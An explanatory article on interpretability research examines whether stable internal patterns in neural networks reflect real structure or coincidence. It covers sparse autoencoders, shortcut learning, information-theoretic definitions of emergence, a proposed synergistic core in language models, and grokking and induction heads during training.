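# Stable patterns inside neural networks: telling meaningful structure from coincidence

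## What stable internal patterns are and how they can mislead

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs with a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody chooses how the finished network will arrange information internally, but researchers find regularities there, such as units that respond to one kind of word, groups of numbers that form a circle, and small mechanisms that recur across networks. Here, a pattern is any such regularity in a network's weights or in the numbers it computes from an input, and a stable pattern is one that persists while something else changes. Many writers call such patterns emergent, a word with several competing formal definitions.

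A pattern that survives a hundred thousand training steps, or reappears when the network is retrained, may be something the network needs. Stability alone doesn't show this, because a coincidence that runs through the whole dataset will also reappear every time, as will a quirk of the network's design or of the researcher's measuring tool.

### Activations, features and circuits

When an input passes through a network, each layer turns one list of numbers into the next. These numbers are called activations, and the list at each layer is that layer's representation of the input. A neuron is a single position in the list. Researchers usually treat a list of *d* numbers as a point in a space of *d* dimensions, which lets them describe patterns along any direction in that space, not only along a single neuron's axis.

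Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions to this stream:

$$h' = h_{\text{in}} + \text{Attn}(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

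The attention part consists of several attention heads. For each token, a head gives every token in view a share, with the shares summing to one. It then mixes information from those tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's stream separately. Because every component adds its output to the stream, a researcher can isolate what any one head contributed.

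Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to treat single neurons as units of meaning. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and that neurons can acquire mixed meanings even when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own. This mixing has led researchers to study features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that has been proposed as one unit of meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, such as heads and neurons, where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the network works with.

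Researchers can look for a feature with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation model that accepts English or French. The researcher records the activations of its first hidden layer on many sentences, labels each record with the sentence's language, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds, information about the language is present in that layer. Researchers make a more ambitious claim when they propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them, as the mechanism of one behaviour. In the well-known induction circuit, two attention heads jointly continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B … A" the network predicts "B". Researchers test such proposals by ablation, which means removing or overwriting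 a component or direction and seeing how the output changes.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data, so a new seed gives an independent repetition. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Together with existing runs, this gave ten seeds per size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints.

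### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer of *d* numbers holds more than *d* features, inspecting neurons one at a time will not separate the features. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network. They run the first network over a large body of text, record its activations at one chosen place, and train the SAE to rebuild each set of activations from a few directions in a large dictionary.

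The first step is encoding. Call the recorded activation *h*. From its *d* numbers the SAE computes *F* feature activations, where *F* is usually several times larger than *d*:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a detector for one feature. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, the term $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result up or down, and the function ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. After successful training nearly all the entries of *z* are zero on any given input, which is what "sparse" refers to. Decoding runs the other way:

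$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The decoder multiplies the direction of every active feature by that feature's activation and adds up the results. Training then lowers a loss with two parts, the squared error of the rebuilt activation and a penalty on the total amount of feature activity, with λ as the price:

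$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

An invented two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Let *h* be (3, 4), ignore the shift terms, and let the dictionary hold three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of (1, 0) and four of (0, 1) rebuild *h* exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of (0.6, 0.8) also rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the description with a single active feature. The penalty also pushes that feature's strength below the 5 needed to rebuild *h* exactly. With only (0.6, 0.8) active, at strength *z*, the loss is (5 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 5 − λ/2. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect.

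The training penalty is on the sum of the activations because the more direct measure, the number of active features, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it to work out which way to adjust the weights. The decoder's directions must have length one. Otherwise, the SAE could double every direction and halve every activation, which would halve the penalty without changing the output or making anything sparser. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations for each input, a variant called TopK.

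The output is a set of unlabelled numbers. A researcher or a language model labels each feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and describing what they share. The rebuilt activations also never match the real ones exactly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

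### Stable over steps, over runs, over data

A pattern can be stable over training steps, over repeated runs with new seeds, or over changes of data (this last is often called invariance), and it can be stable in one of these ways but not another. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs of waterbirds from photographs of landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training set have water behind them, a situation borrowed from *ShortcutProbe* (2025). Neuron 12 becomes active on waterbirds at step 2,000 and stays that way until training ends at step 50,000, so the pattern "neuron 12 is active on waterbirds" is stable over steps. When the network is trained again with a new seed, neuron 40 is active on waterbirds and neuron 12 responds to something else. The pattern is therefore not stable over runs, although the looser pattern "some neuron is active on waterbirds" recurs in every run.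 But if that neuron was responding to the water, it will be inactive on photographs of waterbirds on dry land, so even the looser pattern will not be stable over a change of data.

Whether a pattern is stable depends on how finely one describes it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state the general principle that an explanation may hold across conditions at the level of the computation while the components that carry it out keep changing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) similarly found sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that almost never reappeared when they retrained the SAE with another seed, although the region of activation space that those features jointly covered did reappear.

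The gap between stability across training steps and stability across runs is measurable in real models, at least in their answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between a run's earlier checkpoints and its final one reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, levelled off, and then climbed from step 10,000 to the end. Some of that climb is inevitable, since the final checkpoint must agree with itself. Agreement between runs with different seeds peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Each run's answers became more stable, but different runs settled on partly different answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar early convergence and later divergence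 in the probabilities that models assign to the next token. Only their larger models converged again late in training.

### Five accounts of why a pattern is stable

Researchers who find a stable pattern usually hope that the network uses it and that it follows a lasting regularity of the task. A good example is a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face). Sharkey and colleagues recount that it learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as waves, and that researchers understood the method only afterwards. The rules of arithmetic are the same in every dataset, so the regularity behind the pattern cannot disappear.

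The network may also use the pattern as a shortcut. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcuts formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries no such information. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. This definition excludes the cases that *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) concentrates on, where the core features determine the answer completely in the training data but are harder to learn. The spurious part then adds no information, but a network may still rely on it because it is easier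 to learn. It is therefore more useful to define a shortcut broadly, as a pattern that the network uses, that follows a coincidence of the training data, and that fails when the coincidence ends.

Other patterns may be traces of data statistics that the network does not use. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined how language models represent numbers and found periodic structure, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, in every model studied. The paper attributes this shared structure to shared training data and tokenization. It also shows that the periodic signal is necessary but not sufficient for a probe to read off a remainder, such as whether a number is odd or what its last digit is. Models with much the same signal differed widely in how well a probe could do this. A periodic signal alone is therefore weak evidence that a model calculates with remainders.

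A pattern can also come from the architecture or the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). Attention sinks, the large share of attention that many heads give to the first token, are a much-discussed possible example. A clearer example is that features tend to line up with single neurons inside an MLP. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special there, whereas nothing in the residual stream singles out any axis. The alignment therefore reflects the design more than what the network learned. We can call such patterns, and traces of simple data frequencies, "by-products" when they seem to reveal a computation that did not produce them.

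Finally, the measuring tool may have created the pattern. In the two-dimensional case above, suppose the network really represents two concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that they often occur together in the proportion three to four. If an SAE has room for a feature along (0.6, 0.8), its penalty would still favor one combined feature, and the same feature could appear after every retraining because the penalty doesn't change. Results can also vary when the network stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's seed, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. People's interpretations can vary too. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which people assigned very different meanings to the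 same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which dataset supplied the example sentences.

The same pattern can fit two or more of these accounts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran SAEs on transformers with random weights as a null model, which is a network that lacks the learned structure in question and so gives a baseline for comparison. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models, though they tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure that a random network preserves, or that the random network may amplify or even introduce such structure. The first explanation is based on data statistics and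 the second on architecture, and both could be true. The SAE may also contribute, since it is built to return sparse features. Similarly, the bird classifier uses water as a shortcut, but if large learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations, as the 2025 paper on learning rates reports, then how much it relies on water depends on the optimizer's settings as well as the photographs. An explanation is identifiable when the available evidence fits it and fits no incompatible rival equally well, and a pattern's stability is seldom enough evidence to establish that.

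### Whether a pattern is there, in use, and worth keeping

Three questions need separate answers: is the pattern there, does the network use it, and do people want it kept?

Probes test whether a network contains some information, which can be quite different from whether the network uses it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed language models that were counting the letters in words. In most layers the probes read the correct count with over 80% accuracy, and the count was present even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. Probe accuracy dropped at the final token of the prompt, so the count did not fully reach the position from which the model produces its reply.

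Researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it uses a property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises one such method, amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used in 2021. They removed a property from the representation and measured how the model's behaviour changed, using the removal of an equal number of random directions as a control. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the heads. A large effect shows that a component matters, but not what it does.

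Experiments on a network can't determine which patterns it should keep. Sharkey and colleagues note that inspecting a network's internals might reveal reliance on spurious correlations, but that deciding which features are supposed to be relevant may take human judgment. For example, a water detector is necessary for classifying landscapes but is a defect in a bird classifier. In the case of the letter count that never reaches the answer, the network makes little use of a pattern that its developers would presumably like it to use more.

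## Theories of emergence and what they require of a pattern

### Real patterns and shorter descriptions

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description that is shorter than the complete record of the data and still predicts the data. For an image, the complete record is a list of the colour of every dot. One of his examples is an image of stripes, like a bar code, with random specks on it. If such an image has 900 dots and nine of them are the wrong colour, the complete record takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes a short phrase plus about 90 bits, since ten bits are enough to pick out one position among 900. If half the dots are wrong, mentioning the stripes saves nothing, and there is no longer a pattern.

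Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some small groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid while keeping their shape. Someone tracking a glider can predict where it will be a hundred steps later without calculating every cell, and will be wrong only if the glider hits something on the way. Dennett thought avoiding all that calculation was worth the occasional error. He also accepted that two observers could pick out different patterns in the same data, a crude one with many exceptions and a finer one with few, and that both patterns could be real.

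Dennett's test is easy for a pattern in a neural network to pass. With attention sinks, for example, the short description "mostly the first token" predicts much of the full table of attention shares, so the pattern counts as real whether the network needs it or it is a by-product of the architecture. The test does exclude some descriptions, such as a label for a neuron that fails to predict when the neuron is active. But a description that passes may be useful only to the researcher.

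### Coarse-graining inside the network

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want the network itself to use the shorter description. Their minimum requirement for emergence is a coarse-graining, meaning that a few summary variables replace many detailed ones and the shorter description still predicts the system. Fluid dynamics is their standard case. It describes water by quantities such as mass and pressure and ignores the position of each molecule. The summary variables screen off the details, so that someone who already knows the summary gains nothing for the prediction by learning the details too. Krakauer and colleagues add that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

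1. Scaling: adding more generic components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as at a phase transition, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
3. Compression: the system holds compressed representations and uses them to become more accurate or more efficient.
4. Novel bases: the system acquires new basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which it encodes regularities.
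5. Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help the system with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate two settings in which people speak of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts, such as molecules, produce complex behaviour by following simple rules. Quartz, for instance, produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model gets its complexity by taking in structured information from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model individually, towards a target. The training data may therefore have more or less programmed an impressive ability into the model, and Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call such an ability emergent.

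Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone can't establish emergence in a language model. A researcher has to find coarse-grained variables inside the network and show that, once these are known, individual weights and activations add nothing to the explanation of the behaviour. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, which looks like a compressed model of the game. Krakauer and colleagues remain cautious because a later study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and because they consider the evidence that the network relies on the board representation to be weak. They find a result by Guth and Ménard on image networks more persuasive, in which the statistics of the learned features changed qualitatively at the point where the error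 on new data peaked before falling again.

This use of the word is much stricter than the one that became popular in AI. As Krakauer and colleagues recount, Wei and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolation. On three-digit addition, for example, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights scored 1%, 8% and 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected that some of these jumps come from the metric. If an answer counts only when all three digits are right, and errors are independent, accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93% per digit would produce the same scores. Other studies have disputed how widely this objection applies, but even a genuine jump would not show whether the network had reorganised internally.

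### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A different group of researchers defines emergence by how information is spread over a system's parts. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much knowing *X* reduces one's uncertainty about *Y*. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. When two sources carry information about a target, partial information decomposition splits the total into four amounts:

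$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source alone. Unique information (Un) is available from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. If two coins always land the same way and *Y* copies them, all the information is redundant. If *Y* says whether two independent fair coins match, all of it is synergistic, because seeing one coin alone leaves the chance of a match at one half.

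Each source's own information is the sum of its redundant and unique parts. This adds two equations to the formula, but three equations can't fix four unknowns, so a researcher has to choose a definition for one of the amounts. A common choice, called minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) and *I*(*X*₂; *Y*). The choice can change the result. For example, let *Y* be 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1. The two bits together carry 0.81 bits of information about *Y*, and each alone carries 0.31. The minimum rule gives a redundancy of 0.31 and therefore a synergy of 0.5. Another definition counts as synergy only the information that could be disclosed about *Y* without revealing anything about either bit separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026) apply that definition to the same example in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information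 decomposition* and obtain 0.31 for synergy.

They propose the framework because AI researchers speak of emergence in attention heads, in teams of AI agents and in pairs of humans and AI systems without a shared criterion, so nobody can compare the claims or properly dispute them. Their criterion is that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. Testing this exactly is rarely possible, since the number of terms in the decomposition grows so fast that six sources are already too many. For larger systems Riedl and Rosas recommend, among other tests, a score that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, had introduced:

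$$\Psi = I(V; V') - \big[\, I(X_1; V') + I(X_2; V') + \dots + I(X_n; V') \,\big]$$

Here *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the system's *n* parts, *V* is a summary of the whole system that the researcher suspects is emergent, and *V*′ is the same summary at a chosen later time. The first term measures how well the summary predicts its own future. The sum adds up how well each part alone predicts that future. If Ψ is positive, the summary predicts more than the parts' individual contributions added together.

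Rosas and colleagues tested the score on Dennett's own example. They let two travelling shapes approach each other on a 15-by-15 Game of Life grid, ran the rule for 1,000 steps, and took *V* to be the types of shape present. The types at the start carried 0.99 bits about the types at the end, and Ψ was 0.58, so the 225 individual cells accounted for only about 0.41 bits. Dennett believed in gliders because they allow prediction with little computation. The information score supports a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that no single cell reveals much about what the shapes will become.

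### Worked cases

Two very small systems show what kind of pattern has a high Ψ. The first has two bits that look random, but their parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) never changes. From 00 the system may go to 00 or 11, and from 01 to 01 or 10, with equal chances. Let *V* be the parity, and let even and odd be equally likely at the start. The present parity determines the next one, so the first term is 1 bit. Neither bit alone gives any information about the parity, so both terms in the sum are zero, and Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If the parity stayed the same at each step with probability 0.9, Ψ would be 0.53 bits.

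In the other system, two identical bits keep the same value *V* forever, and *V* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The present value of *V* gives 1 bit of information about its future value, but so does each of the two identical bits on its own, so Ψ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. With a hundred copies, Ψ would be −99 bits.

The low score is correct here in that two copies contain no synergy, but a negative Ψ doesn't prove that synergy is absent. The sum counts shared information once for every part that holds it, so enough copying can outweigh synergy elsewhere in the system. Take three parts that each hold two bits. One bit is the same in all three and never changes. The other bits vary at random, except that the parity of the three stays constant. If *V* consists of the shared bit and the parity, the first term is 2 bits and each part contributes 1 bit to the sum, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1. Two identical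 bits get the same score, although this system contains one bit of synergy. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that subtracting redundancy repeatedly makes the criterion less general but a positive result more reliable.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the repeated subtraction. Its simplest correction adds back *n* − 1 times the information that all *n* parts share. This gives −1 + 1 = 0 for the two identical bits and −1 + 2 = 1 for the three-part system, which matches the true synergy in both cases. The last column of the table gives Dennett's measure, the number of bits needed for a full record of 1,000 steps once the reader knows the rule.

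| System | Ψ | Corrected Ψ | Actual synergy | Bits to record 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random bits with constant parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,001 instead of 2,000 |
| Two identical constant bits | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 instead of 2,000 |
| Three parts with a shared bit and a constant parity | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2,002 instead of 6,000 |

The correction makes a large difference on more realistic data. Sas and colleagues simulated flocks of ten birds, with the centre of the flock as *V*. When the birds did not avoid one another and circled together rigidly, the correction raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. In looser flocks, it raised the score only from 0.63 to 0.78. For real schools of ten fish, the score rose from −0.01 to 0.98. But when they applied every further correction their method allows, the rigid flock scored higher than the loose one, reversing the original order. They call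 for more simulations before drawing a firm conclusion. For now, how systems rank by emergence depends partly on how many of these corrections the researcher applies.

Riedl and Rosas warn that a positive Ψ may reflect only the summary's own predictability when the sum is close to zero. In the parity example, we can check directly that the two bits together determine the next parity and that neither does so alone. In a real network, *V* might depend on something outside the measured parts, such as a layer the researcher left out. Its current value could then predict its next value well, and Ψ would be positive without any synergy among the parts.

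The score also depends on what counts as a part. The parity system can be described by its first bit and its parity instead of by its two bits. This loses no information, but parity is now one of the parts, so Ψ = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. Rosas and colleagues accept this and define emergence only relative to a chosen division into parts. The choice of parts is a serious complication for neural networks, because researchers can divide the same activations into neurons, attention heads, layers or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A pattern that is emergent over neurons would not be emergent over autoencoder features if one of those features corresponded to it.

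### A synergistic core in language models

The most ambitious application to language models so far is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues. They gave several open models 60 short prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to imagining life under water, and had the models write a 100-token reply to each. At every token they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, which routes each token through a selection of specialised sub-networks called experts, they recorded the experts instead.

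They then estimated how much information each pair of heads carried forward from one token to the next synergistically, and how much redundantly. For each head, they averaged the synergy and redundancy values over all the pairs that included it. They ranked the heads on each average and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. Heads in the middle layers scored as mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. This held in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and for the experts in DeepSeek. The team calls the middle region a synergistic core and compares it with a similar arrangement that earlier work had reported in the human brain.

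To find out whether the architecture alone produces this arrangement, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied the analysis to training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. At the earliest steps, the ranks showed no order across the layers. The hump in the middle appeared gradually and then remained. Training is therefore necessary for the pattern in this model, but Pythia-1B is the only model they followed through training.

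They also switched off heads or experts in four models. Doing this in order from most to least synergistic changed the predicted probabilities of the next token more than doing it in random order. In a separate test, they added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This reduced accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

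The fine-tuning experiment updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. Each version had five runs. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best results on MATH. It led the random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by 5.0, where the standard deviation measures the spread between runs. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, there was no significant difference. Because there were only five runs per version, the standard error on the lead of 1.4 is roughly 0.7. The advantage over random heads could therefore be anything from negligible to very large, though the redundant half did clearly worse.

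It is less clear whether synergy explains these results. A head can rank high because it has a lot of synergy or because it has very little redundancy. If a head carries information that no other head has, removing it will do damage even if it integrates nothing. The synergistic heads are also mainly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the comparison confounds synergy with depth. A fairer control would compare heads of high and low synergy within the same layer. The evidence about the middle layers also conflicts, since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which other researchers removed or skipped these layers with little loss. They suggest that those studies used tasks that required little integration of information, which is plausible but needs testing.

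The measurements are also coarse. The length of a head's output measures how strongly the head writes into the residual stream, but not what it writes, so two heads that write unrelated things will look redundant if their output strengths rise and fall together. The analysis leaves out the MLP layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights. Because it considers only pairs of heads, it would also miss any information that needs three heads at once, just as no two of three random bits reveal anything about the parity of all three. It is also unclear exactly how the study computed redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give a formula that takes a minimum separately for each value of the target, whereas Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum mutual information. Rosas co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

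### Useful copies and shared coincidences

Synergy is a poor guide to which patterns a network needs. Suppose that fifty neurons in a translation model each show perfectly whether the input is English or French, that the two languages are equally common, and that the language stays the same throughout a text. With the language as *V*, Ψ is 1 − 50 = −49. The correction raises this to zero, and an exact decomposition would find no synergy either. The pattern is therefore not emergent by Riedl and Rosas's criterion, yet the model may use it for every word it translates. The redundancy also helps the model, which can lose several of these neurons without losing the information. Riedl and Rosas associate redundancy with robustness and synergy with fragility, since the failure of one part can destroy synergistic information.

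The other two theories would give different results for these neurons. The neurons do very well on Dennett's test, because one column of data replaces fifty. They probably also meet the minimum requirement of Krakauer and colleagues, since a single variable, the language, would screen off the individual neurons. Similarly, the identical bits in the table above allow the greatest saving in description and have the lowest synergy. Synergy also doesn't guarantee usefulness, since the parity of two neurons could predict its own future perfectly even if no later layer computed it.

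None of these theories distinguishes a pattern that follows a cause from one that follows a coincidence. The score Ψ belongs to a theory of "causal emergence", but Rosas and colleagues explain that with observational data "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another. If every waterbird in the bird classifier's training photographs has water behind it and no landbird does, then "there is a waterbird" and "there is water" are true of exactly the same photographs. They shorten the description of the data by the same amount and carry the same information about every neuron, now and at the next step. Any score a researcher calculates from those photographs must therefore be the same for both.

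Krakauer and colleagues' generalisation condition comes closest to separating meaningful structure from coincidence, because it concerns tasks beyond the original one. They also warn that apparent abilities may depend on shortcuts. But the condition is one of five, and a pattern can qualify as emergent without meeting it. A network can also succeed at a new task because the same coincidence holds there. If someone reuses the bird classifier to tell ducks from pigeons, and the ducks are again on ponds, the water detector will do well.

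## Observing patterns as they form during training

The theories above can't distinguish a pattern from a coincidence that always accompanies it. Checkpoints show the order of events, which a finished network doesn't. If a model could already do a task before a pattern appeared, the pattern can't be how the model first did it. If the ability and the pattern grow together, the pattern may be the mechanism, although a third change could be driving both. Checkpoints also show whether a pattern stays stable as training continues, as the synergistic core did in Pythia-1B once it had formed.

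### Modular addition and delayed generalisation

The best-understood case is a small transformer that learned modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on new ones. Test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

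Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished network. It turns each number *a* into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network's first layer of weights supplies the sine and cosine of this angle for each input. The attention and MLP layers then add the angles of the two inputs, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, by means of a standard identity and the matching one for the sine:

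$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer *c* with a weighted sum of cosines:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. The network studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would separate right from wrong answers only narrowly. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, its total is about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

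To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five increased the loss considerably, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They then used these ablations to define two measures for every checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. A memorised table of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should increase its loss only slightly.

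| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network relied more and more on the algorithm for its training answers, but the test loss did not show this. Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. The algorithm works with smaller weights than the memorised table, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the table, causing test performance to jump. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together. A sudden rise in accuracy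 can therefore be the last step of a gradual internal change, and the length of the delay depends on the training conditions.

However, nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump, because they depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network. The measures are also specific to one task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) did find both grokking and periodic features in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks can learn different circuits for the same sums when the training settings change.

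A researcher with the wrong measure may also miss a pattern. Earlier studies of networks trained on modular multiplication found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a Fourier transform that suits addition but not multiplication. For any prime, there is a number whose powers leave every possible nonzero remainder when divided by that prime, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents. If the prime is 7, that number can be 3. Since 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6, 2 × 6 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. A Fourier transform over the exponents reveals a few clear frequencies. A researcher who used the first transform to follow such a network through training would not have seen this sparse structure form.

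### Induction heads

Induction heads, which complete "A B … A" with "B", were the first widely cited example in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't build the two-head circuit that induction requires, showed neither change. When the team altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too.

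Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, though they said their evidence for these models was mainly correlational. They suggested that models might learn to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would make induction heads and several other mechanisms possible.

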